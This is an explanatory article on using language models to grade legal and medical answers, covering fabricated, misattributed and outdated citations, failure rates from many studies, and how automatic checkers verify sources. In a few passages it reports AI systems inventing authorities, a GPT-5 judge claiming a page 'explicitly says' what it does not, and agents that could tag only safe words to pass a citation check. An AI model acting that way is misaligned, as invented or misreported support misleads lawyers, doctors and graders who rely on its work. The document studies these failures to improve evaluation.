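Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it sit an exam that includes writing a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write judgments for the 2025 exam. The official examining committee graded them, and so did GPT-4o, which had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

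One criterion, worth up to 30 points, was whether the judgment used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", so the judge's task explicitly included assessing whether the cited provisions were real.

| Judgment written by | Legal provisions, committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
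| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three judgments and GPT-4o passed them comfortably.

Citation errors were among the reasons for failure. Claude cited articles that don't exist and misapplied others. GPT-4.1 took its provisions from the exam question and added rulings that were irrelevant or misapplied. Bielik, a smaller Polish model, mostly repeated provisions from the question without interpreting them. The committee also found contradictory reasoning, wrongly allocated costs and, in GPT-4.1's case, a legal issue that the facts did not raise.

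GPT-4o gave the same 28 points to a judgment with invented articles and to one that mainly copied real ones from the question, which suggests it did not assess individual provisions. Having the correct legal analysis didn't prevent this, perhaps because an analysis shows which provisions are relevant but doesn't prove that an article it leaves out is invented.

The study has only three judgments from one exam, and GPT-4o is now an old model. It was also marking a broad quality out of 30, which is harder than deciding whether an answer meets a narrow criterion. A current judge with a detailed rubric would probably do better. Still, the gap between 0 and 28 is very large, and the criterion explicitly required the laws to exist. Adding the word "existing" to a criterion evidently doesn't let the judge check whether the laws are real.

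Appearances also influenced the human examiners. Karp and colleagues report that the committee's first impression was of formally correct, well-written judgments, and that it found the faults only on closer reading.

### Testing a judge with an invented authority

Nagl cites the Polish result as an example of a judge missing fundamental errors, and proposes seven safeguards for grading with rubrics: a rubric written for the task, quoted evidence for every credit, test answers with known outcomes, repeated runs, comparison with independent human grades, referral to a human examiner, and a record of how each grade came about. The quoted evidence and test answers bear most directly on citations.

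The judge quotes the passage that earns the points as evidence, and a program checks whether the passage is in the answer. If it isn't, Nagl treats the mismatch as the grading system's error, and the answer must never lose points for it. A match shows only that the passage is in the answer. The judge may still have misread it, since a writer may state a rule only to reject it, or the passage may not deserve the points.

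The program can confirm that the words "*Firkus v. Harms*" appear in the answer. This catches a judge reporting a citation that isn't in the answer, but it doesn't check whether the cited case exists.

The test answers, which Nagl calls probes, are more demanding. The tester makes a controlled change to a real answer and decides beforehand how the score may move. For example, removing a decisive reason must lower the score, and adding padding or an invented authority must not raise it.

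For the Minnesota question, the tester would take an answer that states the deadline correctly but cites no case, and add an invented supporting case. If the criterion names § 145.682, the invented case earns no credit. If the criterion asks for a relevant Minnesota case, a judge that gives mention credit will raise the score and fail the probe. Mention credit for unlisted authorities is therefore incompatible with this safeguard.

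A judge could pass the probe by rejecting every case it doesn't recognise, but it would then deny credit to some sound answers. A tester could detect this with a second version of the answer that cites a real but obscure Minnesota case and should earn the points. To get both versions right, a judge would need to know Minnesota case law unusually well or be able to look up the cases.

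## How cited authorities fail, and how often

When graders accept citations without checking them, the amount of false credit they give depends on how many citations are bad and in what way. A quick search exposes some faults, but others go unnoticed even in a careful reading of the source.

### From the invented case to the overruled one

A fabricated citation fails as soon as someone looks for the source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects examples from court filings. In one, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". Other filings paired the name of one case with the volume and page number of another, so a reader who searches for only half of the citation may still find a case.

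A misattributed citation passes that test, so the reader has to open the source to catch it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues found an example when they tested legal research tools in 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?*. Westlaw's AI tool stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, and it credited this rule to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The case is real and concerns this question, but the court held the opposite.

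In a medical example from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a model answering a question about mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 stayed at about 91%, and attached an identification number from PubMed, the index of medical papers. The number belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. But the efficacy figure was roughly right, and the answer named the correct trial. A judge who failed the whole claim because of the wrong identification number would deny credit for sound content.

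Misattribution can be hard to detect even when the checker has the source. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted 40% to 63% of citations to authorities that discussed the right legal topic but made a different point.

An inapplicable citation is even harder to notice, because the source is real and the answer describes it accurately. An accurate summary of a Wisconsin decision does not establish Minnesota law. Similarly, in the statin recommendation that Kaul and Khurshid describe, the guideline did recommend the drug, but for older patients. To notice the fault, a reader has to compare the source with the facts of the case.

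A source may give no sign that it is out of date. When asked what standard applies to abortion regulations, LexisNexis's research tool gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* test and which, as Magesh and colleagues point out, no court has overturned. A reader could find the test in *Reynolds*, confirm that the case still stood, and still get the law wrong.

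Medical guidelines also go out of date. The American Heart Association and its partners published a new cholesterol guideline in 2026, so an answer that cites the 2018 version accurately may now give outdated advice.

### What the percentages count

Studies of these failures use different denominators. Some report the share of citations that fail, some the share of claims, and some the share of answers with at least one failure. These rates can differ widely for the same model. If each citation has a 5% chance of being bad, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with ten citations contains at least one bad one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

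Averaging can also hide failures. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had seven AI systems write research reports on 72 Chinese legal tasks, and scored every cited authority from 0 to 1 on whether it exists. Farui, a commercial legal product, scored 0.94 when averaged report by report, but only 0.66 when averaged over all 360 of its citations. Averaging by report gives a report with two citations as much weight as one with fifty, so a few reports full of bad citations barely lower the score.

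For mention credit, the failure rate per citation is usually the most useful, because a criterion that asks for a relevant case often depends on a single citation. The failure rate per answer is a better indicator of whether a lawyer or doctor could rely on the whole document.

### How often models invent authorities

In 2023, *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* reported that 98.1% of 162 references from GPT-3.5 were fake, as were 20.6% of 257 from GPT-4. Those figures are far too old to describe current models, but models still invent references.

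In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The figure was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

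Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined to give a reference more than half the time. When it did give one, it invented the paper 21.3% of the time. A model can therefore lower its rate by declining more often, which is sensible but makes the rates hard to compare.

The task was also unusually hard. Fifty of the 69 missing references were fabrications that had got into print, so there may not always have been an obvious real paper to find. Even when a model identified a real paper, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When it got them wrong, it usually named the right first author and invented the others. A judge who recognises the first author and the title would have little reason to suspect the rest.

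Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations. The share of citations that did not exist, or that paired a case name with the wrong reference, fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. These are minimum failure rates, because a real case cited for the wrong rule counted as a success.

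The newer models also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and less famous ones, which a judge is less likely to recognise.

Invented citations continue to reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts show that the problem is common in absolute terms, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such a mistake.

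The strongest current models do much better, at least with statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026) compared 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law, all of which exist. Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940, of which one does not exist. At the other extreme, 53.0% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, did not exist.

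This result may not carry over to cases or medical papers, which are far more numerous than the sections of a statute book and aren't in a closed, numbered list. It also doesn't show that the models chose the right sections. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each model's citations with the court's using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the two lists match exactly. From memory, twelve of the 13 proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Some of the mismatches were probably harmless, because a section the court did not cite can still be relevant, but the fact that a section exists is clearly weak evidence that it was the right one to cite.

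### Real sources that do not support the claim

Magesh and colleagues provide the best-known baseline for commercial legal tools. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions to three products that search legal databases before answering and to GPT-4 without search. Lawyers and other experts on the team graded the answers by hand.

They separated correctness from groundedness. A correct answer is accurate and relevant. It is also grounded if its main claims cite sources that support them, and "misgrounded" if the cited sources do not. For example, an answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

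"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. LexisNexis's tool and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%. An answer that cited nothing for its main claims counted as incomplete, because it made no false statement about a source.

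These figures count answers, and they combine wrong statements of law with correct statements attached to the wrong source, so they are not rates of bad citation. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for LexisNexis, so each had more chances to contain an error. The products have also changed since 2024. The study is still good evidence that a working link to a real case does not make an answer reliable.

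Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and sells legal AI, has since built a benchmark called CoCoBench. It records what a system cited and where the system found the source, and checks whether the source supports the claim (Alexander, 2026, *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*). This is stricter than Yu and colleagues' instructions, also from Thomson Reuters, which give credit for a mention.

In August, Alexander (2026) reported in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that experienced lawyers had reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 long tasks and preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. Alexander argues that misattribution can be more dangerous than fabrication because everything about the citation looks credible. I find that persuasive in light of *Robers*, but the article gives no rate for either fault.

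*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that splits a medical answer into statements and has a model check them against the sources the answer cites. Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model that wrote them, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement.

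Those last two figures also show that errors cluster. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of answers with only five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement. The observed figure is much lower, which suggests that some answers had many unsupported statements while others had none.

Jeong studied three open-weight models that could use ten biomedical search tools. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, had identifiers that did not exist. A model judge compared the claims with the titles and abstracts of the real sources and found that 15.9% of 4,649 citations did not support the claim at all. With a judge from a different developer, the figure was 10.6%. If graded answers had similar rates, credit given just for citing a source would be wrong for roughly one in nine to one in six citations.

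Jeong published these verdicts before any medical expert had checked them, and a small check by non-experts flagged fewer failures. The share of citations with only partial support is also unclear, because Jeong gives it as 28.1% in one place and 46.7% in another.

Jeong found a much higher rate in the reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Nearly all their citations led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers did not support the claim, so Jeong did not use the answers as a source of correct citations. An expert who copied one of these unsupported citations into a rubric would require graded answers to repeat the model's mistake.

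### How much support is enough

The failure rate also depends on how much of a claim the source has to support. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models answered 222 synthetic questions and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. A model judge then assessed each claim, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations. Its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper.

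Depending on the model, 33.8% to 79.0% of quoted claims passed the strict standard, which required the quotations to support every point in the claim. The pass rate rose to between 83.1% and 100% when the quotations had to support at least part of the claim.

For example, Claude Opus 5 advised a patient to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks, so the claim passed the lenient standard but failed the strict one.

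Outright failures were rare. Across all 14 models, the quotations gave no support to 118 of 7,049 quoted claims, or 1.7%, and contradicted only two. Another 1.6% of claims were faulted mainly for applying the guideline to a broader group of patients than the quotation covered. This was a favourable test, because the models were given the relevant sections.

Many claims failed the strict test because Claude Opus 5 quoted too little. Its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, but this rose to 85.1% when another model looked for the missing evidence in the sections Claude had read. The higher figure is more relevant for grading whether the guideline supports the claim, while the lower one matters if a doctor has to verify the claim from the quotation alone.

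### What changes when a model can search

A model that can look up sources should invent fewer of them, so its remaining errors should mostly be choosing the wrong sources or misstating their contents. The evidence supports this for statutes and, less directly, for medical papers, but the evidence for court cases is more complicated.

In the Thai study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested the same models with and without a search tool. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal invented 11.1% of the sections it cited from memory and almost none with search. The strongest models already invented very few sections without search, but search helped them choose the right ones. With it, the F1 scores of the 13 proprietary models rose to between 0.46 and 0.66. When given the court's sections directly, the models scored 0.86 to 0.92, so most of the remaining gap came from failures to find and select the right law.

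A search tool only helps if the model uses it. Several small models in the Thai study rarely or never called the tool and continued to invent sections, in some cases about a fifth of those they cited. Jeong similarly found that more than 15% of GLM-5.1's identifiers did not exist. Most of these were clinical trial numbers that the model supplied from memory, even though it had a tool to look them up.

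Li and colleagues ran the most informative test for legal support. They gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, progressively more search tools and scored each citation on whether the authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim. The scores are averages that include half marks, not pass rates. For example, an expired statute gets half a mark for existence.

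| Search tools | Statutes and regulations cited | Exists | Described faithfully | Supports the claim | Cases cited | Cases not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 837 | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.897 | 4 | 1 |
| Statutes | 805 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.883 | 2 | 2 |
| Statutes and cases | 849 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.881 | 146 | 29 |
| Statutes, cases and web | 814 | 0.924 | 0.960 | 0.884 | 73 | 25 |

For statutes, the results fit the expected pattern. Without tools, the existence score fell 0.090 short of perfect and the support score 0.103 short. With statute search, the shortfalls were 0.055 and 0.117, so existence improved and support problems made up a larger share of what remained. The changes are small, though, and chance may explain some of them.

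Access to a case-search tool did not stop the model from citing cases that nobody could find, and it greatly increased the number of citations to check. Without the tool, the model cited only four cases, one of which the checkers could not match to a real decision. With it, the model cited 146, and 29 had no match. Some of those may be real decisions missing from the databases.

Even when a cited case exists, a report can misdescribe it or cite it for a claim it doesn't support. Li and colleagues had a model revise the reports after telling it which citations they could not find. Almost all the cases in the revised reports existed, with an average score of 0.98, but they scored only 0.78 for faithful description and 0.76 for support. One report from another system, Alibaba's Qwen deep-research agent, cited a real judgment for the view that a transfer of land-use rights was a gift contract,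 although the court had rejected that argument when a party made it.

The same deep-research agent cited the most authorities of the seven systems, 1,381, and had the lowest overall reliability score, 0.72. GPT-5, working without search, cited only 176 and scored 0.86. The systems differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that citing more causes errors, but it suggests that a rubric which gives points for each relevant authority could favour the report with more bad citations.

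For medicine, the comparison is less direct because the studies used different models and tasks. Topaz and colleagues found that 2026 models without search invented 35.3% of references, while the models with search tools in Jeong's study invented 0.7%. Search may not explain the whole gap. Even with search, Jeong found substantial rates of unsupported claims, as did Wu and colleagues. Checking only that a source exists would miss nearly all the failures Jeong found.

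### Finding the wrong version

Search can also lead a model to an outdated version of the right section. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cited law that the legislature had since amended or repealed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the figure was 67.1%.

In a 2014 case, a woman died leaving no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim because the relevant section did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that reads today's text will conclude that the sister should receive the money, and it will cite the same section number as the court.

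As with the amended Minnesota deadline, checking the section number does little to reveal that an answer relies on the wrong version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the correct section in either its old or its current wording. Where an amendment had changed the rule, the current wording lowered the models' grades by 0.45 points out of 10, but their citation scores changed by only 0.04. Grades fell further for repealed law, by 0.79 points, because the current statute book had no provision for the models to find.

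A search tool limited to the law in force on the date of the decision recovered some of these losses, but only for models that used it. Few graders would notice the difference. None of the 53 legal benchmarks that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked graded a model on which version of the law it had applied.

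## How a citation can be checked against its source

To check the Minnesota deadline by hand, a lawyer would open § 145.682, find the paragraph on the second affidavit, compare it with the answer and confirm that the text is current. An automatic checker goes through much the same steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | The whole answer | Each citation with the exact claim attached to it | The extract has too much or too little of the claim |
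| Match | The citation | A real document, or no match | Name variants, wrong numbers, gaps in the database |
| Fetch | The document | The passage that should support the claim | Paywalls, missing page numbers |
| Compare | The claim and the passage | Supported, partly supported, contradicted or not addressed | The passage is on the right topic but makes a different point |
| Apply | The source, its legal or clinical status, and the facts of the question | Whether the source governs this question | No record of amendments or later decisions |

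Mistakes carry forward. If a checker extracts the wrong claim, it can read the source perfectly and still return the wrong verdict.

### Extracting the claim

Suppose an answer reads: "The second affidavit is due within 180 days after discovery commences, Minn. Stat. § 145.682, and the court must dismiss the claim if the plaintiff never serves it." The citation is in the middle of the sentence, so the checker has to decide whether it covers only the deadline or the dismissal rule as well. The answer may cite the same section later for a different claim, so the checker needs a separate entry for each use of a source.

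Li and colleagues create such entries for LegalCiteTrust, their benchmark of Chinese legal research reports. Each entry holds the reference, the surrounding text, the claim that the citation supports in the report, and candidate text from the source. A language model can help pick out the claim, but it may also reword the claim and remove the error that the checker should find. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues made the model copy case names, quotations and holdings word for word when they built their test set from court briefs.

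*DR.CREDIT* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training web research agents, avoids most of the guesswork about which words a source supports by requiring the agent to wrap those exact words in a tag with the source's number. This works well if the grader controls the format of the answers, but a benchmark that compares finished products usually has to accept whatever citation style each product uses. An agent could also tag only the safest few words of a sentence, leaving the rest unchecked.

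### Matching the citation to a document

Statutes are the easiest sources to match because they are numbered and come from a closed list. Li and colleagues look up each cited law and article with a program, so they don't need a model to judge the citation. One report relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation", which sounds official but matched nothing in their legal databases, so the citation scored zero.

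Court cases are harder to check. An answer may cite "Rygwall v. ACR Homes" when the court's own title uses "vs." and includes "Inc", and the checker should treat these as the same case. It also has to look up both the name and the reference to catch citations that pair one case's name with another's reference.

A search can fail to find a real case. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that returned nothing from CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, confirmed 40 through other searches and left 33 undecided. A grader using a checker like this needs an "undecided" verdict, as Nagl recommends, or it will withhold credit from sound but obscure cases. Li and colleagues are stricter and give an unmatched case zero, because readers should be able to verify an authority for themselves.

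Li and colleagues had a legal expert audit their verdicts on whether cited authorities exist. The expert agreed with the verdicts on 98.8% of 257 citations to statutes and similar texts, but on only 86.9% of 107 citations to cases. Checking existence takes little effort for both, but it is more reliable for statutes.

Another approach limits which sources an answer may cite. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, an agent answers questions about treatments by searching two medical databases. Every search result begins with a list of identifiers, and a program records them all. If the answer cites anything outside this record, it loses 6 points, more than the 5 it can earn for correctly giving the direction and size of the treatment's effect.

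The program doesn't need to judge anything, so two runs of the check on the same answer will always agree. But failing the check doesn't mean a source is invented, because a real study that the agent remembers from training also counts against the answer. And because one of the search tools returns summary records without abstracts, an agent can pass the check by citing a study after reading only its title.

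A link can work even if the page doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested citation checkers on a report full of deliberate errors. In that report, 98.4% of the links opened, but the linked pages supported only 18.4% of the claims.

### Getting the passage

Lawyers often cite the exact page that supports a claim, but the official page numbers of many American cases appear only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In Liu and colleagues' study, 19.9% of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Their GPT-5 agent caught 95.2% of altered quotations, which a checker can detect by searching the text, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers.

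Many citations give no page, so the checker has to search the whole opinion. Liu and colleagues allowed their agent 30 steps for each excerpt from a brief. GPT-5 reached that limit on 29.5% of the test excerpts, although the typical excerpt had only two case citations. It often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed. It missed some invented cases, mismatched names and altered quotations, and 36.7% of the misses analyzed came from running out of steps. The longest brief they collected has more than 1,000 citations, so a checker would have to split a brief that long into many separate jobs.

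In medicine, the full paper is often behind a paywall, so the checker has only the abstract. A claim about a dose or a subgroup may appear only in the full text, in which case a check against the abstract should return "not addressed" even if the citation is sound. Summaries can cause a similar problem. The Dr.Credit agent reads webpages through another model, which extracts evidence and writes a summary within a limit of 2,048 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) per page. If the extract omits an exception, a later check based on it can't take that exception into account.

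### Deciding whether the passage supports the claim

With the claim and passage side by side, there are four main possibilities. For the Minnesota affidavit:

- **Supported:** the answer puts the deadline at 180 days after discovery commences and cites § 145.682.
- **Partly supported:** the answer adds that the period runs from when discovery *should* commence, but still cites only § 145.682. That reading comes from *Firkus*.
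- **Contradicted:** the answer puts the deadline at 180 days after the lawsuit starts and cites the current § 145.682.
- **Not addressed:** the answer gives the correct deadline for a claim against a doctor, but cites § 544.42, which doesn't cover doctors.

A claim fails the check if the cited source contradicts it or doesn't address it. A grader has good reason to distinguish these cases, because a contradicted claim probably means the answer is wrong, while a claim the source doesn't address may well be right, with only the citation wrong.

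*Is this Citation on Point?* uses a model to judge, yes or no, whether a cited source supports the claim it is cited for. The model receives a paragraph from a court opinion or brief, with one citation marked, and the text of the cited page (or the whole case if the citation gives no page). It then works through the four headings that American law students use to analyse a case. Under "issue", it checks whether the source addresses the same legal question as the paragraph. Under "rule", it identifies the relevant principle in the source, and under "analysis", it assesses whether that principle supports the claim. Under "conclusion", it gives the verdict with a short explanation. The instructions treat ambiguous or indirect references as generally insufficient.

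Zhu and colleagues use a more mechanical procedure, which isn't specific to law. Their judge splits the claim into separate propositions, keeping every number, date, condition and qualifier, and looks for direct support for each. It accepts paraphrases but not plausible inferences as support. The claim scores 2 if the sources support every important proposition and contradict none, 1 if they support at least one, and 0 otherwise. When in doubt, the judge gives the lower score.

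Splitting the claim helps most when it rests on several sources. If the answer cites both § 145.682 and *Firkus* for the 180 days and their starting point, neither source supports the whole claim, but together they do. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the judge score the sources jointly as well as one at a time. They combine the joint score, J, with the share of sources that support the claim individually, S, using the harmonic mean:

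support = 2JS ÷ (J + S)

Suppose an answer cites three sources, of which two fully support the claim and one is irrelevant. J is 1 and S is 2/3, so the score is 0.8. The irrelevant source lowers the score, which discourages padding an answer with citations.

Other graders require less for full support. The citation prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another method for training research agents, counts a statement as fully supported when the source supports "most" of its information. Claude Opus 5's aspirin advice, whose quotation left out the 12 weeks, has only partial support under Zhu and colleagues' rule but could have full support under this looser definition. That omission might matter a great deal to a doctor.

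Li and colleagues divide the comparison into two judgments. *Fidelity* is whether the report describes the source correctly, and *applicability* is whether the source supports the report's point. One report failed on fidelity when it presented an argument that the court had rejected in the land-use case as the court's own view.

Another report failed on applicability. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law for the claim that the ordinary right to revoke a gift does not cover a gift of property in a divorce agreement. The article is real, but on its face it supports the opposite conclusion, because it allows a donor to revoke a gift before the transfer and none of its few exceptions is for divorce agreements.

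Li and colleagues give each citation a score of 1, 0.5 or 0 for each of existence, fidelity and applicability. Leaving out a key condition, for instance, lowers the fidelity score to 0.5, and stretching a source beyond what it supports lowers the applicability score to 0.5. They multiply the three scores, so a 0 on any of them makes the citation's overall score 0.

In a further test of how much the extra judgments help, a model revised its reports using the results of all three checks. The average citation score rose from 0.74 to 0.89, compared with 0.81 when the model was told only which citations could not be found. Part of the larger gain may come from citing less, since the reports revised with all three checks cited 74 cases instead of 104.

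### Deciding whether the source applies

A source can support a claim word for word and still be the wrong authority, which a checker can't detect from the claim and the passage alone. Zhu and colleagues give their judge only the claim and the passage, and instruct it to ignore how authoritative the source is. It would therefore treat a blog and a national guideline alike if both contained the claim. It would also pass an accurate summary of a statin recommendation that doesn't apply to the patient because of their age, if the age appears only in the question.

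Records can partly establish whether a law is still in force. Li and colleagues' program looks up the status of each statute and gives an expired one only the half mark for existence. This is useful as a warning but crude as a grade, because old law sometimes governs. A lawyer dealing with a Minnesota lawsuit from 2013 might need the old deadline, so the checker needs the date of the events as well as the date of the statute.

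Li and colleagues make no similar deduction for cases, which receive full marks for existence once the program finds them. They acknowledge that countries where past decisions bind courts may need other tests, such as how later courts have treated a case. CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law, so a checker that relies on it can't test this for American cases. Even a record of overruled cases would not have included *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, because no court had overturned it, although the test it describes was no longer law.

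The main experiments in *Is this Citation on Point?* leave out statutes, overruled cases and whether a decision is binding. A small additional test replaced the correct citation with a closely related case that the original authority either criticises or distinguishes as not applying to its facts. Depending on the model, checkers caught 71% to 100% of the distinguished cases and 68% to 95% of the criticised ones. There were at most 37 altered citations of each type, so the differences between models mean little.

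Relevance is a matter of judgment in medicine too. *EvidenceAgentBench* deducts 4 points for citing an irrelevant study, and a model judge decides when to apply the penalty. In the main test, a second judge from another developer agreed with the first on 94% of all decisions. This penalty accounted for most of the disagreement and was enough to change the agents' ranking.

### How well checkers tell right from wrong

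Automatic checkers are good at detecting an authority unrelated to the claim, but much worse at detecting an error when the cited passage is nearly right. *Is this Citation on Point?* measures this by altering real citations: replacing the case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case cited nearby, or keeping the case and changing only the page.

Across 14 model configurations, checkers caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the cases taken from nearby and only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. The same test also tried a stricter prompt, which told the model to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a passage just for being on the right topic. These are some of the results for court opinions, with the ordinary prompt first and the stricter one second:

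| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

The stricter prompt made every model reject more bad citations, but also more valid ones. The benefit outweighed the harm for Claude Opus 4.6, while Gemini 2.5 Flash began rejecting more than a third of valid citations.

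GPT-5 made up support for about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it accepted, which is more worrying than the mistakes themselves. In one example, the paragraph quotes a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation leads to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something like the quotation. It may have relied on the paragraph, or on its memory of a well-known case, instead of the page.

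When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation in a paragraph that contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. A simple text search would have caught nearly all of these cases. A grader can apply the same check to the judge by having it copy out the supporting passage and using a program to confirm that the passage is in the source. The judge would still have to decide whether the passage supports the claim, but it could no longer rely on an invented passage.

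The danger for rubric grading is smaller than the low scores for wrong pages suggest, though. A citation to the wrong page of the right case inconveniences the reader, but the case may still support the claim. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the assumed labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may have been acceptable. The scores are better evidence of how closely models read than of how often they would give false credit.

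Results are much better when the model has the whole opinion and the error is in the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used a model to write 3,396 short statements about recent decisions of New York's highest court, in the style of the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The cited decision supports a quarter of the statements, contradicts half and doesn't address the rest. The best models classified up to 97% of the statements correctly.

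Unsupported claims were harder to detect than contradicted ones, probably because a contradicted claim conflicts with a specific passage in the source. Accuracy dropped most on statements that introduced a plausible precedent the decision never mentions. Searching the decision for the precedent's name would catch most of these without a model.

A checker that has to find the citations and sources for itself does worse. Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors planted in their test excerpts, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were really planted errors. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, was more careful. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. (Some of the agents' other flags were also useful, since they turned up more than ten genuine typing errors in the original briefs.)

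The share of a checker's rejections that are mistaken depends on how common bad citations are. Suppose 10 of 100 citations name an unrelated case, and a checker catches all 10 but also rejects 11% of the valid ones, roughly as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. It would reject 10 bad citations and about 10 good ones, so about half of its rejections would be mistakes. If a grader automatically withheld points for each rejection, it would wrongly deny credit about as often as it rightly denied it.

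### Which way the errors go

Leung and colleagues compared eight judges on both kinds of mistake. They took a long report on 25 general subjects, from calculus to penguins, and altered about 60% of its sourced claims, for example by changing a date or linking to an irrelevant page. This produced 624 claim-citation pairs. Each judge decided whether the source in each pair was relevant and whether it supported the facts, making 1,248 decisions. Six models voted on the correct labels, and a human reviewed every decision, including the 378 on which the models disagreed.

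One altered claim is that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a *finite* sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

The table gives each judge's F1 scores for passing citations and shows whether the judge found support more or less often than the correct labels indicate.

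| Judge | F1, relevance | F1, factual support | Claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 | too few |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 | too many |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 | too few |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 | too few |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 | too many |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 | too few |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 | too many |
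| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 | too few |

All eight judges were too strict on relevance. They passed between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources, although 79.3% were relevant. Part of the cause was the prompt's instruction to consider whether the source provides "supporting information". A judge could easily read that as a reason to fail the calculus textbook.

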